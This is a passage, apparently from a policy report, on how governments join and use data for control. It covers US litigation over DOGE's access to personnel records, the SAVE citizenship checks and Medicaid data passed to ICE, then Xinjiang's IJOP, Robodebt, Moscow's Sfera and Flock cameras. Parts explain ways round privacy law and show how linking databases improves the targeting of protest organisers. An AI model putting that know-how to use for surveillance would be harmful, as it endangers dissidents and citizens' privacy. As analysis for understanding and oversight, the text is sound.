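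Rulers cannot quickly supply a population with phones, but companies usually have already done so. *Lessons from Aadhaar* (2019) reports that in sub-Saharan Africa 55% of people had no official identity record, while 67% had a mobile phone subscription. Russia's law also shows how a state can do without phones. Under it, a summons counts as delivered seven days after it enters a database, whether or not the recipient has seen it.

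Tolerance of error is the condition that most separates a system of control from a public service, because a ruler can accept mistakes whenever other people suffer the consequences. But a state that makes enough ordinary transactions unreliable will annoy people whose support it wants. Russian estate agents, for example, now have to worry about deals collapsing over a stranger's summons.

Emergencies are hard to manufacture, although a ruler can exaggerate or prolong one. They can make a system easier to approve or impose, but they don't ensure that it is built on time or stays in use. The war let Russia's parliament pass the conscription law in minutes, but the register was still late. The pandemic persuaded people in China to scan a code at every door, which no city there could easily have demanded in 2019. After China dropped its zero-Covid policy in December 2022, guards in most places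 stopped checking the codes, and a red code no longer kept anyone in a station.

A ruler can keep the data small only if the aim is narrow. Zhengzhou's officials needed just a list of names and one colour. The Russian state had an inherited set of numbers, a war, a new system and no need to ask permission, but it still took two years to launch the register because the data came from so many bodies and so many others had to act on it. It could have had a simpler travel blacklist much sooner. A ruler who wants to block a few thousand known opponents can therefore move at the speed of the health codes, while one who wants to know enough about 25 million people to decide what each of them may do should expect a timetable closer to Russia's.

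## Whether law can keep government data apart

Americans have had a shared identifier since the 1930s, when the Social Security Board began numbering workers so that employers could report their earnings. The federal government has long had the money and computers to combine its records, but for decades the law discouraged this. Since 2025 the Trump administration has tried to join many of these records, and its opponents have taken it to court. The judgments in these cases are good evidence on whether technical difficulty or law does more to keep government data apart, because they record what officials built, how long it took and who stopped them.

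### Why Americans have no central file

In the 1960s officials proposed a data centre that would combine the records of several federal agencies, probably by Social Security number. After a public outcry, Congress held hearings and eventually passed the Privacy Act of 1974. Judge Sparkle Sooknanan retells this history in *League of Women Voters v. U.S. Department of Homeland Security* (2026), a decision of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia about a citizenship database. She quotes a congressional source on the aim, which was to prevent "anything resembling a '1984' personal dossier on a citizen".

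The Act bars an agency from disclosing a person's record to anyone, including another agency, without that person's consent, unless an exception applies. One exception covers staff of the same agency who need the record for their work. Another covers a "routine use", which must be compatible with the purpose for which the agency collected the record. An agency that creates or changes a database must publish a notice explaining whose records the database holds, where they come from and who may see them. It must also tell Congress and give the public at least 30 days to comment on any new use.

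Suppose a federal health agency wanted to send the nurse's address to investigators looking for demonstrators. Its lawyers would have to argue that catching demonstrators is compatible with paying for medical care, or find another exception. If the agency relied on a new routine use, it would have to announce that use a month in advance.

By the 1980s agencies were using computers to compare whole databases, such as payrolls and welfare rolls. The Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act of 1988 requires them to sign a written agreement before sharing records for such a match. Congress added that nothing in the Act authorised a "national data bank that combines, merges, or links" people's records from different agencies, or the direct linking of agencies' computer systems.

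These laws have gaps. The matching rules mainly cover comparisons that check eligibility for benefits or use federal payroll records, and they exempt some matches that investigators make when they already have a named suspect. Congress also declined to authorise a national data bank but did not forbid one, so a government that wants one can look for the authority in another statute.

### The order against silos

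In March 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against "information silos". The law professor Catherine Crump explains in *The government's massive data dragnet isn't about efficiency* that the order directed agencies to share information within and among themselves, and to obtain "unfettered access" to state data from federally funded programmes. An executive order cannot repeal a statute, so the privacy laws still applied.

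The government had a good argument that keeping agencies' data apart cost money. GAO estimated that federal agencies made about $162 billion in improper payments in the 2024 financial year. Some of this money went to people who had died or who earned too much to qualify, and the agency that paid them often could not see the record that would have shown this. Congress had already given the Treasury temporary access to Social Security's full list of deaths, and the Treasury said in January 2025 that this had prevented or recovered $31 million in five months. At that rate, the access would save less than 0.05% of the improper payments each year. Many other links between agencies' data would probably save money too, but Congress can approve them one at a time, for a stated purpose, as it did with this one.

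Brookings' *Privacy under siege* (2025) noted reports that the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting team led by Elon Musk, might be trying to create a central government database. According to EPIC, a privacy group that has sued the Trump administration, the data analysis company Palantir had reportedly been chosen to build it. Palantir denied that it was building a master list of Americans. In *Resisting the Menace of Federal Data Consolidation*, Schwartz and Trujillo (2026) describe the effort to consolidate federal data as chaotic and identify three waves: DOGE's access to agency databases, the sharing of records with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), and the checking of state voter rolls.

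### Twenty administrators

From January 2025 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) gave DOGE staff access to its records on tens of millions of federal employees, retirees and job applicants, so DOGE did not have to connect any systems there. Twenty people received administrator-level permissions without completing the required privacy training, according to SC Media's *Federal judge rules OPM access for DOGE personnel was unlawful* (2026). Hackers had already stolen the records of about 20 million people from OPM.

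On 20 October 2026 Judge Denise Cote ruled that OPM had broken the Privacy Act by disclosing its records to DOGE staff and by failing to protect them. She found no evidence that a plan to modernise the agency had led it to grant such sweeping access. Trujillo (2026), in *Victory! Court Rules OPM Data Disclosure to DOGE Is Unlawful*, writes that many of the DOGE staff had already left the government and that OPM had withdrawn their access. He works for EFF, which helped to bring the case.

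The ruling came 21 months after the access began. OPM had argued that the case was pointless because it had since tightened its procedures, but Cote replied that the government could undo the changes if she dismissed the case, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Administration Must Face Lawsuit Over DOGE Data Access*. She has not yet decided on a remedy. Federal News Network's *OPM unlawfully let DOGE access sensitive federal employee data, judge rules* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs want the government to delete any copies that DOGE staff kept.

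Similar lawsuits went differently. In March 2026 two unions and an advocacy group lost their attempt to keep DOGE out of the Treasury's payment system. The judge held that they had not challenged a "final agency action", which the law on suing agencies requires (Bloomberg Government's *DOGE Defeats Unions' Bid to Deny Access to Treasury Payment Data* (2026)). Another case, about the labour and health departments and the consumer finance regulator, depended on whether DOGE staff were really employees of those agencies. If they were, they could fall under the Privacy Act's exception for agency employees who need a record for their work. The judge refused to rule for either side before the facts were settled, according to Bloomberg Law's *DOGE Data Access Lawsuit Shifts to Fight Over Employment Status*. If a president can satisfy the exception by putting loyal staff on an agency's payroll, the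 Act offers little protection against the president's own team.

### A citizenship database in 58 days

The Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements programme (SAVE) dates from 1986. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) runs it so that public bodies can check whether an immigrant qualifies for benefits. Until 2025, officials normally had to look people up one at a time by immigration number, and the system usually held nothing about people born in the United States.

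On 25 March 2025 Trump ordered DHS to give state and local election officials a free way to check voters' citizenship, and told the Social Security Administration (SSA) to make its databases available. The two agencies signed an agreement on 15 May. On 22 May, 58 days after the order and without having published a notice, they launched a version of SAVE that could search Social Security records, including those of citizens by birth, and accept whole lists of names at once.

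According to the District Court, a search now works like this:

1. An election official fills in a spreadsheet with each voter's name, date of birth and full or partial Social Security number, and uploads it.
2. SAVE sends the details to the SSA, which looks for them in its master file of number holders.
3. The SSA tells DHS whether the name, birth date and number match, and sends codes for citizenship and death. If the official supplied only part of the number, it sends DHS the whole one.
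4. If the SSA's record shows that the voter is a citizen, SAVE reports this and stops.
5. If the record suggests that the voter is not a citizen, and an immigration number is available, SAVE searches other federal databases, and staff review the result.
6. If SAVE still can't confirm citizenship, the official must ask the voter for proof.

This took so little time because the agencies had a simple question and the identifiers needed to match records already existed. The SSA had a national file with a reliable Social Security number for almost everyone, and many states held at least the last four digits of their voters' numbers. In the study of the 2012 election, those four digits distinguished real double voters from strangers with the same name and birthday.

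The SSA could not supply accurate citizenship data because it had never needed them. People do not have to tell the SSA when they become citizens, so someone who got a number as a foreign student may still appear as a foreigner 20 years later. The D.C. Circuit's *League of Women Voters v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (2026) describes a League member who tried and failed to correct such a record before the November 2025 elections. DHS's privacy reviews in July and September 2025 warned that gaps in the data could produce false results and concluded that the new SAVE did not comply with the Privacy Act. Officials had overcome the technical difficulties quickly partly by accepting a system that they knew would make mistakes.

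### What the checks found

The government told the Supreme Court that the new SAVE had checked more than 65 million voters in 26 states and flagged 28,635 of them, about one in 2,270, as potential noncitizens, according to NPR's *The Supreme Court revives a controversial data system for citizenship checks* (2026). Texas ran its whole list of 18 million voters, and SAVE flagged 2,724, or about one in 6,600.

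Some of those people were citizens. The Washington Times (2026) reported that a quarter of the flagged voters in Travis County, Texas, had already proved their citizenship. If that share applied everywhere, SAVE would have flagged about 7,200 citizens who had documents on file, as well as citizens who did not. One county may not be typical. The organisations suing the government complained that it had never published an error rate. Texas officials cancelled the registrations of some citizens who did not respond to requests for proof.

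Supporters of the system can reply that noncitizens are barred from voting in federal elections and that most states had no good way to find them. A flag alone does not remove anyone from the roll, since DHS tells election officials to contact the voter first. The check required no effort from the great majority of the 65 million. The State of Texas (2026), which joined the case on the government's side, pointed out that federal law already requires DHS to answer a state that asks about a person's citizenship. On this view, the new SAVE only lets DHS answer faster.

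The harms, though, fall mostly on naturalised citizens. The benefits depend on how many of the 28,635 flagged people were noncitizens, which nobody has established. Even if all of them were, they would make up 0.04% of the voters checked. DHS has also received the full Social Security numbers of people who gave a state only four digits in order to vote.

### Who stopped it, and for how long

The League of Women Voters, some of its state branches and EPIC sued in September 2025. DHS published the missing notice on 31 October, 162 days after the launch, and the SSA followed on 12 November. Both agencies asked for comments but said the changed system was already in effect. On 17 November Judge Sooknanan refused to suspend SAVE because the plaintiffs had not yet shown that it would do them irreparable harm.

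By the following summer Texas had used the new system, and some of the League's members had received letters or lost their registrations. On 22 June 2026 Sooknanan set the system aside. She held that it violated the Social Security Act's ban on disclosing Social Security numbers and related records, as well as the Privacy Act's disclosure limits and notice rules. She also found the agencies' decision arbitrary and cancelled the two notices.

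The government asked the appeals court to suspend the ruling, arguing in its *Emergency motion for an immediate administrative stay and stay pending appeal* (2026) that no law prevented it from telling states whether it could verify a voter's citizenship. On 4 September the D.C. Circuit refused by two votes to one. The majority relied heavily on the government having made its main argument about the Social Security Act only after it lost. Judge Gregory Katsas dissented because he thought SAVE was returning information about people the states had already identified, not handing out their Social Security numbers. Smith (2026) notes in *D.C. Circuit Keeps SAVE Block Amid Clashing Court Orders*, a post on a conservative legal blog, that the government now faced a conflicting order from a federal court in Florida.

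The government applied to the Supreme Court on 8 September. On 25 September the court let SAVE resume until the appeals are over, according to its docket. Three justices dissented.

In *Department of Homeland Security v. League of Women Voters* (2026), the Supreme Court majority relied on a 1996 law, which Congress passed when some cities were forbidding their employees to report immigrants to the federal authorities. Under that law, "notwithstanding any other provision" of law, no government body or official may restrict anyone from sending DHS information about a person's citizenship or immigration status. The majority reasoned that Congress would hardly protect the sending of this information and leave it illegal under the Privacy Act, so the 1996 law probably overrides the privacy statutes. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson answered that the 1996 law restrains officials and agencies, whereas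 Congress's own statutes prohibited the disclosure. The majority called that distinction illusory, because laws operate through the people who enforce them. *Supreme Court revives DHS use of flawed immigration database for voter purges* (Knutson, 2026) quotes Jackson's view that burdening or disenfranchising "even a few lawful voters" outweighed any harm to the government.

The administration therefore relied on a 30-year-old immigration statute and needed no new legislation. This was possible because the 1988 Act declined to authorise a data bank but did not ban one. The decision is provisional and its reasoning covers only citizenship and immigration status, so it would not obviously let DHS collect tax returns or medical notes. But everyone in the country has a citizenship status, so a database justified this way can include the whole population.

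The government built the system in 58 days. The system then ran for 396 days and handled tens of millions of searches before a judge set it aside. The government needed 95 days to get it back, so the law has delayed it by about three months so far.

### Data that someone else owns

The Justice Department had less success in getting the voter rolls themselves from states. It demanded complete files, including driving licence and Social Security numbers, from 49 states and Washington, D.C. At least 18 states agreed, according to *Federal judge shuts down Trump DOJ's nationwide voter roll crusade* (Rivas, 2026), an article on a site founded by a Democratic election lawyer. The department sued 30 others but failed to force any of them to comply, News From The States reported. Three weeks before the November 2026 elections, the same outlet wrote in a headline that the drive had "mostly failed".

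On 9 October Sooknanan struck down the whole policy, as CBS News' *Judge strikes down DOJ's policy of reviewing state voter rolls* (2026) also reported. She barred the Justice Department from running its nationwide programme on the files it already had. States could still run their own lists through SAVE.

The department had tried to fit the voter files into an existing database of people under investigation, arguing that anyone on a voter roll could count as the subject of a voter fraud inquiry. Sooknanan called this "nonsensical". Accepting the argument would have extended an exception for suspects to every registered voter.

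State officials could refuse because the president does not employ them. The Constitution leaves most of the running of elections to the states, so a state election chief who refused risked a lawsuit but not dismissal. The head of the SSA, whom the president can dismiss, had agreed to share data within two months. The federal government easily got state data when officials were willing to share it, but the data stayed separate when they wanted to keep it. Whether the federal government got a person's state data therefore depended on the politics of the state they lived in.

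The threat of losing federal money can weaken this kind of refusal. In 2025 the Department of Agriculture told states to provide the names, addresses, birth dates and Social Security numbers of everyone who had applied for food aid in the previous five years, or risk losing funds, according to OPB (2025). A state that could refuse the Justice Department might find it harder to refuse the agency that funds its residents' food aid.

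### From a health record to a map

The states and the federal government jointly run Medicaid, the health insurance programme for people on low incomes. In June 2025 federal health officials gave DHS data about millions of recipients in a few states, and a group of states sued. In December 2025 the judge let ICE receive basic details, such as addresses, of people who were in the country unlawfully, but still barred it from receiving health information or citizens' records.

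The agencies did not keep to that limit. Court filings in July 2026 revealed that Medicaid officials had improperly shared data about millions of people with ICE, which had passed it on to Palantir (Joffe-Block, 2026, *ICE shared Medicaid data it wasn't supposed to have with Palantir*). The public learned of this only because the states were already in court and the government had to answer their questions.

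ICE wanted the data mainly to find people. Its own records often have old addresses, while patients have good reason to give clinics their current ones. In April 2025 ICE agreed to pay Palantir about $30 million for ImmigrationOS, a platform for choosing whom to deport and tracking who has left. In January 2026 the news site 404 Media described a related Palantir tool called ELITE (Enhanced Leads Identification and Targeting for Enforcement). It puts possible targets on a map and opens a file on each person, with a score for how likely the address is to be current. Some of the addresses come from the health department. An officer can look for a street with many pins and send a team there.

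An agency with a court order to deport someone has a legitimate need for that person's address, and the judge accepted this. The objection is that ICE is using health records for a purpose patients never agreed to, a clear case of function creep, and that some families may stop seeing doctors. Sharing the data again took little technical work. Addresses need no translation between formats, and matching one to a person requires a name, a birth date and perhaps an identifying number, all of which Medicaid holds. The law was the only serious barrier to sharing the data, and officials sent more than the judge had allowed.

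### Ways round the law

A government can avoid the rules on sharing by buying data from companies. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to obtain a week or more of a suspect's location history from a phone company. But many apps also collect their users' locations, and brokers sell that data. Government lawyers have argued that agencies don't need a warrant to buy what anyone else could buy. Police can also use private networks of licence-plate readers, which no agency had to build.

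The Privacy Act does little to stop agencies from buying data from brokers. Its disclosure rules apply when an agency gives out records that it holds, so they do not stop a broker from selling to an agency. If officers search the data on the broker's own website, the agency can argue that it never held a database that required a notice. In 2023 DHS's inspector general found that ICE, the border agency and the Secret Service had used bought location data without following the department's privacy rules. The House passed a bill in April 2024 that would have required a warrant for such purchases, but the Senate never voted on it.

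Agencies can also exempt many law enforcement databases from the duty to let people see and correct their records. National security systems often operate without any public notice, as the FBI's warehouse of copied case files did. Employees may see colleagues' records when their jobs require it. Each of these exemptions has a sensible purpose, since a detective can't warn a suspect and a payroll clerk must see salaries. But they are widest for the police and intelligence agencies, which someone seeking control would use first.

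Copying is the simplest way around legal limits on combining government data. An administrator can copy a database in an afternoon, while a lawsuit over it takes months or years. Judge Cote could end DGE's access to the personnel files, but to undo its effects she would have to know who had made copies and where those copies were. The Justice Department's voter files had already gone to DHS by the time Judge Sooknanan ruled. An order against using data is also hard to enforce, because an investigator who has learned an address from a forbidden file can usually find a lawful source for it afterwards.

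Officials who break the Privacy Act risk little. Criminal prosecutions are very rare, and in 2012 the Supreme Court held that people cannot recover damages for distress alone when an agency wrongly discloses their records. Someone whose health file went to ICE would usually have to show a financial loss.

### A German limit on analysis

Police in the German state of Hesse were using Palantir software to search several of their own databases together, thousands of times a year, and Hamburg had passed a law to allow something similar. In February 2023, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court found that both states' laws violated the right to informational self-determination, a person's right to decide how others use information about them. The court had first recognised this right in 1983, in a case about the national census.

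The judges held that automated analysis can be a new intrusion even if the police obtained every record lawfully. Joining the records can reveal relationships and habits that no single record shows, and it can sweep in people nobody suspects. If the nurse had reported a burglary or witnessed a car accident, her name would be in the police files and could appear in a search about somebody else. The police therefore need a stronger reason when they include more data or use more powerful software. For the most intrusive analysis, they must have specific indications of a danger to something especially important, such as a person's life.

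This rule would fill several gaps in American law. It applies to the analysis itself, so it would hold whether the police collected the data, bought them or received them from another agency, and whether they analyzed the original or a copy. It also ties the legal standard to the power of the software, so the standard should rise as AI makes analysis easier. The American rules mostly concern the transfer of records between agencies, and AI does not change the legal status of a transfer.

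German police kept using the software after the ruling. The court struck down Hamburg's law but gave Hesse until the end of September 2023 to rewrite its own, which it did, keeping its platform. Police in Bavaria and North Rhine-Westphalia also use Palantir's products, and campaigners have challenged Bavaria's law. The court allowed analysis under certain conditions, but outsiders cannot easily check whether officers meet them in each search. Germany has not yet had a government determined to ignore the court, so its example shows that judges can write a better rule but gives little evidence of how well the rule would hold up under pressure.

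### How to tell whether legal limits last

The American cases are too recent to settle whether law can keep government data apart, and several could still turn out differently.

The courts' final reading of the 1996 law will matter most. If they decide it covers only a yes-or-no answer about one person's citizenship, the privacy statutes will still restrict most sharing between agencies. If they decide it also covers addresses, employers or family members, because these help DHS establish someone's status, the statutes will do little to restrict the sharing of any data related to immigration.

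Getting a government to delete data is a harder test of the law than getting a court ruling. Cote could order the government to destroy any copies of the personnel files and have an independent auditor check the agency, its contractors and their backups. British officials destroyed the hard drives of the identity register in public, but the ministers they worked for wanted it gone. Legal limits would look much stronger if an agency deleted useful data against its own government's wishes.

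Agencies' behaviour before anyone sues would also help show whether the Privacy Act limits them. DHS published its notice 162 days late and lost nothing by the delay. If agencies began to announce new links 30 days in advance, and sometimes dropped them after public comment, the Act would be limiting them as Congress intended. Researchers could track this by comparing the number of notices each year with the number of links that auditors later find.

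Finally, a legal limit needs to hold when the party in power changes and during emergencies. Many of the states that refused to hand over their voter rolls had leaders who opposed the president, so their refusal partly reflects partisanship. Refusals by officials of the president's own party would be better evidence. In the years after the September 2001 attacks, the FBI filled its data warehouse and Congress put up little resistance, even though the Privacy Act was in force throughout.

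## How much control partial and faulty data allows

Courts and old software may keep some of a government's databases apart, and the records it can reach may contain many errors. How much this protects people depends on what the government is trying to do. Errors hinder a security service less than a hospital, because a hospital that confuses two patients may kill one of them, while a security service that confuses two suspects can arrest both.

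### A test that is 99% accurate

Suppose 1,000 of a country's 10 million people are organising protests, and the police have a program that correctly classifies 99% of organisers and 99% of everyone else. It flags 990 of the organisers, but also 1% of the other 9,999,000 people, or 99,990. Fewer than one in a hundred of the people flagged is an organiser.

When the people you are looking for are rare, a small error rate among everyone else produces far more false hits than true ones. Statisticians call this the base-rate problem. It also affected the US voter checks, because noncitizens are so rare on the rolls.

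Police who must justify their arrests in court can do little with such a list, because a 1% chance of guilt does not justify holding anyone. If each name took an officer one working day to check, checking the list would take about 460 officers a full year. Police who can detain people on suspicion can arrest everyone on the list, about 1% of the population, and have 990 of the 1,000 organisers in custody. The mistaken arrests barely weaken the deterrent. An organiser has a 99% chance of arrest and anyone else has a 1% chance, so people can still greatly reduce their risk by staying out of politics.

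The law-abiding force gains the most from more data. Suppose it gets access to two more databases, each with an equally accurate test whose errors are independent of the others', and it investigates only people who fail all three tests.

| Tests failed | Organisers on the list | Other people on the list | Share of the list that is correct |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One | 990 | 99,990 | 1% |
| Two | 980 | 1,000 | 49% |
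| Three | 970 | 10 | 99% |

Police who join three databases get a list they could take to a judge, while a list from one database is usable only by a force that ignores the law. In this case, the difficulty of joining databases therefore restrains police who need proof much more than police who don't. Joining real databases would help less than the table suggests, because their errors are seldom independent. If one agency copied a wrong birth date from another, the tests that use their records will both be wrong.

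Even a ruthless ruler can tolerate only so many errors, but can tolerate more when the punishment is easier to impose. Nobody has a program that predicts political behaviour with 99% accuracy. In a population of ten million, a program with 70% accuracy would wrongly list three million people. No government could lock up that many people, but it could refuse them train tickets. This is part of why the colour of a health code on a phone was such a convenient means of control in Zhengzhou.

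### Who counts as suspicious in Xinjiang

China's surveillance of Xinjiang, home to about 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims, comes close to testing how much control partial and faulty data allows. Police there use the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), which gathers records on residents and sends officials the names of people to investigate. Much of what outsiders know about its rules comes from the phone app that officials use. The campaign group Human Rights Watch obtained a copy in 2018, had a Berlin security company reverse-engineer it, and published the results in *China's Algorithms of Repression*. The researchers had no password, so they could see what the app required officials to record and check, but could not examine the central computers behind it.

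Officials enter personal details into the platform, down to a person's height to the centimetre and the colour of their car. The platform also tracks the movements of phones, ID cards and vehicles, and monitors electricity use and visits to petrol stations. It files all of this under the person's national ID number, so Xinjiang's police have little trouble matching the data to the right person.

Their use of the data is much cruder. According to the South China Morning Post, officials receive an alert when someone's profile matches any of 36 "person types". Behaviour that counts as suspicious includes avoiding the front door, using more electricity than normal and having WhatsApp. Sania and colleagues say that investigators found simple rules behind the decisions about whom to detain, and no machine-learning predictions.

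Human Rights Watch's *China* (2020) analyses a leaked spreadsheet of more than 2,000 people in Aksu prefecture who were detained after the platform had apparently picked them out. The authorities gave terrorism or extremism as the reason for only about a tenth of the detentions, and accused nobody in that tenth of violence. Most people in that tenth were related to someone under suspicion. One woman was on the list because she had received four calls from a foreign number, which turned out to be her sister's. Others were listed for switching off their phones too often or for being "born after the 1980s".

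Some of the entries record detentions in Xinjiang over what would be clerical errors elsewhere, such as using a phone registered in another name or having two residence registrations. One person was detained after losing an ID card that somebody else then used. A benefits office would have to work out which of two conflicting records was right, but the authorities in Xinjiang treated the conflict itself as a reason to detain someone. Bad data therefore made the system harsher without making it less useful to the people running it.

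Credible estimates put up to a million people in the camps, or about one in 13 of the Turkic Muslim population. The government said in 2019 that it had arrested nearly 13,000 terrorists in the region since 2014. Even if all those arrests were justified, the camps held as many as 77 people for each one, which is close to the ratio calculated above.

All of this took a lot of labour, because somebody had to visit every flagged household. An official who carried out the platform's orders told Human Rights Watch that each area had quotas for arrests, so he and his colleagues began picking up drunkards, lazy people and people who argued with their neighbours. The political scientist Minxin Pei, whom Cheung (2024) interviewed about his book *The Sentinel State*, thinks China's control owes less to facial recognition than to the enormous number of people the party can call on. Xinjiang supports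 his view, because the platform produced names but police, village committees and camp guards had to act on them.

### Debts from an average

Democracies with independent courts can also act on bad data for years. In 2016 the Australian government expanded an automated scheme, soon known as Robodebt, to recover welfare payments it thought people should not have received. The welfare agency had people's own reports of what they earned each fortnight, and the tax office had their earnings for the whole year. When the two did not seem to match, the agency divided the annual figure by 26 and assumed the person had earned that amount every fortnight.

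Suppose a shop worker earned A$26,000 in 13 fortnights, then lost her job and correctly claimed benefits for the other 13. Averaging spreads her wages over the year at A$1,000 a fortnight, so she appears to have earned A$13,000 while on benefits without declaring it. The agency told people in her position to prove otherwise, sometimes with payslips several years old.

The results could be wrong even if both databases were accurate, because the tax office needed only annual totals while the benefit rules depended on fortnights. Similarly, two agencies can mean different things by "household". The government joined the data, which was easy, but skipped the harder work of understanding it. Staff had previously looked into about 20,000 discrepancies a year, while the automated system started about 20,000 cases a week.

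The government demanded about A$1.76 billion from more than 400,000 people. It collected roughly A$750 million before conceding in the Federal Court in November 2019 that a debt calculated this way was unlawful. It then had to repay the money. A royal commission reported in 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal".

Robodebt worked for as long as it did because the agency had reversed the burden of proof. An error normally hurts the side that has to prove its case, which here was the person who received the letter. The courts eventually corrected this, which no court in Xinjiang has done for the people in the camps. But several hundred thousand people had already paid, and the law limited the agency only after individuals found lawyers and sued.

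### Known faces in the Moscow metro

A state can also find potential protesters with data that covers only a few places. Police in Moscow have done this with Sfera, a facial recognition system in the metro that Sania and colleagues say the city introduced to streamline fare payments. Reuters' *Facial recognition is helping Putin curb dissent with U.S. tech* reports that police preventively detained at least 141 people in 2022, based on data from OVD-Info, a Russian group that records political arrests. Police stopped them in the metro on national holidays or when anti-war feeling was running high, such as after the mobilisation that September. Reuters interviewed 29 people stopped in metro stations, and all but one understood from the officers that facial recognition had flagged them. At least 14 heard the name Sfera.

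These police were looking for people they already knew of, not searching 13 million Muscovites for an unknown organiser. OVD-Info reports that officers sometimes admitted that detainees were on a wanted list because of earlier protest cases. Recognising a face from a short list is much easier than predicting who will become an opponent, and it mostly avoids the base-rate problem.

Police also used cameras after protests. OVD-Info's *How Russian state uses cameras against protesters* counts at least 454 people detained in 2021 some time after a protest, 363 of them in connection with one rally for the opposition leader Alexei Navalny on 21 April. The group thinks the increase in these later detentions came from facial recognition and from monitoring social networks. Its figures include only the cases it learned about.

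In 2017, when Moscow announced the facial recognition network behind these arrests, only a little over 3,000 of the city's 160,000 cameras (about 2%) were connected to it, according to *Facial recognition is helping Putin curb dissent*, an extract from the Reuters investigation on the research blog beSpacific. But a metro station has only a few entrances, and most people who want to reach a demonstration in central Moscow have to pass through one. The International Press Institute's *Russia* gives a later figure of more than 180,000 cameras used for facial recognition.

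Moscow also started using facial recognition without waiting for one good system. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *BBC Russian Service uncovers algorithms used in Moscow's facial recognition system* (2022) reports that the city started with three companies' algorithms and later added a fourth, Kipod, which the Belarusian security forces had used to track protesters in 2020.

Russia also has courts, and they made little difference. Reuters found that courts upheld about 90% of 153 guilty verdicts that defendants appealed in camera cases. Courts help with the base-rate problem only if judges demand good evidence.

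### One search box, thousands of owners

A state was in charge in both Moscow and Xinjiang, but the American company Flock Safety, whose number plate cameras are in more than 6,000 cities, sells them to police forces, businesses and homeowners' associations. Each customer owns the data its cameras collect. If the nurse drove to the demonstration, she may have passed several of these cameras, some owned by a shopping centre or a group of neighbours.

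Scattered ownership of the cameras does little to protect people, because all of the cameras run on Flock's software and customers can let police elsewhere search them. In 2025 the news site 404 Media reported that a sheriff's officer in Texas had searched Flock cameras across the country for a woman who had had an abortion. The sheriff said her family had been worried about her safety. EFF analysed police search logs the same year and found that more than 50 agencies had run hundreds of searches connected with protests.

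In June 2026, Sania and colleagues compared six AI systems, with Flock as the main example of a fragmented one. The others were the IJOP, Sfera, British police's live facial recognition vans, Lavender (which the Israeli military used to pick out suspected militants in Gaza) and SlimmeCheck, a welfare fraud detector in Amsterdam. The researchers traced each system through ten stages, including how officials justified it, who built it, how it was tested and who supervises it now. At each stage they looked for features that make authoritarian practices easier, such as links to unrelated government databases or unenforced safeguards.

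They found no clear pattern of difference in these features between democracies and autocracies, though they had expected significant variation. Systems under central control escaped oversight because few people had the power to object, while Flock escaped it because responsibility was divided among so many parties. The company cannot detect when a customer abuses the system, private owners get no legal training, and officers must log a reason for each search but often write something too vague to audit. Informal arrangements also let federal agencies search plate data that state law was meant to keep from them.

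The Israeli military used Lavender to help choose targets despite an error rate of about 10%. Investigative reporters found that analysts spent around 20 seconds on each target and checked little more than whether it was a man. The military says analysts verify every target against its own rules and international law.

The study has limits, most of them stated in the paper. It covers six systems with enough public documentation in English, so the findings may not hold for others. The systems differ greatly in scale and purpose, and information about the secret ones is thin. The study also looked only for features that help authoritarianism, leaving those that restrain it for later research, so it could not have found that fragmentation protects people, even if it sometimes does. Towns can cancel their Flock contracts, and some have, although the cameras in neighboring towns stay in the network.

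Flock's cameras have thousands of owners but share one supplier, one data format and one search page, so the network is fragmented organisationally but not technically. In this case, the organisational fragmentation hampers auditors more than police. Twenty ministries with twenty incompatible databases would also be technically fragmented, which would make searching harder. The study doesn't show that such a government would be equally dangerous.

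### China's blacklists

China has no national score for individuals, although many people outside the country believe the government gives each citizen one that rises with good behaviour and falls with bad. Sania and colleagues also mention the social credit system in passing as one that aggregates data "for behavioral scoring". The government published a plan for the system in 2014, which led to a collection of separate lists and files that courts, ministries and local governments keep for their own purposes. Much of it concerns companies, for example whether a food producer has broken safety rules. Some cities, such as Rongcheng in Shandong province, tried giving residents points, but most people there could ignore them, and the central government later told cities not to punish people for low scores.

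The difficulty of joining up records is one reason the system never became what its critics feared. Agencies were reluctant to hand over records that gave them influence or might expose their mistakes. Companies resisted too. In 2019 the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and Tencent had refused to give customers' loan data to a state-backed credit bureau in which their own affiliates held shares.

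One of the separate lists still has real effects. China's Supreme People's Court publishes the names and partial ID numbers of people who have not obeyed a court judgment, usually an order to repay a debt. About 8.5 million people were on the list in late 2023. They may not buy plane or high-speed train tickets. By mid-2019 the authorities had blocked about 27 million attempts to buy plane tickets and six million to buy high-speed train tickets. To enforce the ban, the court needed only a list keyed to national ID numbers and a connection to the companies that sell tickets.

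Most people on the list owe money, and courts everywhere need some way to make debtors pay. But the journalist Liu Hu found in 2017 that he could not buy a plane ticket because a court had put him on the list after a defamation case. A government could use this one list to keep known critics at home, even if it had failed to build a national score.

The difficulty of joining up computer systems has limited the ambitious version of social credit, at least so far, but not the scheme's simplest and harshest part.

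### What happened to protests and arrests

Most evidence about surveillance comes from individual cases, which cannot show how much difference the technology made. Two studies of China try to measure that difference.

Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, tested whether facial recognition reduces unrest. They matched 9,267 protests, public demands and threats reported in the news from 2014 to 2020 with police contracts that local governments had signed with facial recognition companies. Police buy more of this technology after unrest, so a simple comparison would make the places with the most AI look the most turbulent. To avoid this problem, the economists used the weather, because some conditions make protest more likely, particularly when people are already protesting elsewhere in the country. They estimated how much unrest the weather should produce in each of 344 prefectures,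 then checked whether it produced less where the police had previously bought more AI.

An increase of one standard deviation in the police's past purchases of AI cut the effect of protest-prone weather on protests by about a quarter. Where police had bought both AI and high-resolution cameras, the effect fell by half. Cameras alone made no detectable difference. Neither did AI that banks, hospitals and schools had bought, which makes it less likely that prefectures with AI were just better run.

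The result for cameras is evidence that the difficulty of joining up systems limits power. Footage suppressed protest only when the police also had software to match faces to names, which is a form of record linkage. But the connections were local, and a prefecture did not need a national network to get the effect, since the main analysis left out contracts signed by the central and provincial governments.

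The estimate for AI alone is statistically weak in the simplest version of the analysis but stronger in others. The data include only unrest that reached the news, and police who are good at suppressing protests may also be good at suppressing reports of them, though the economists found similar numbers in counts from Radio Free Asia. They say they don't think AI is the main reason for China's political stability.

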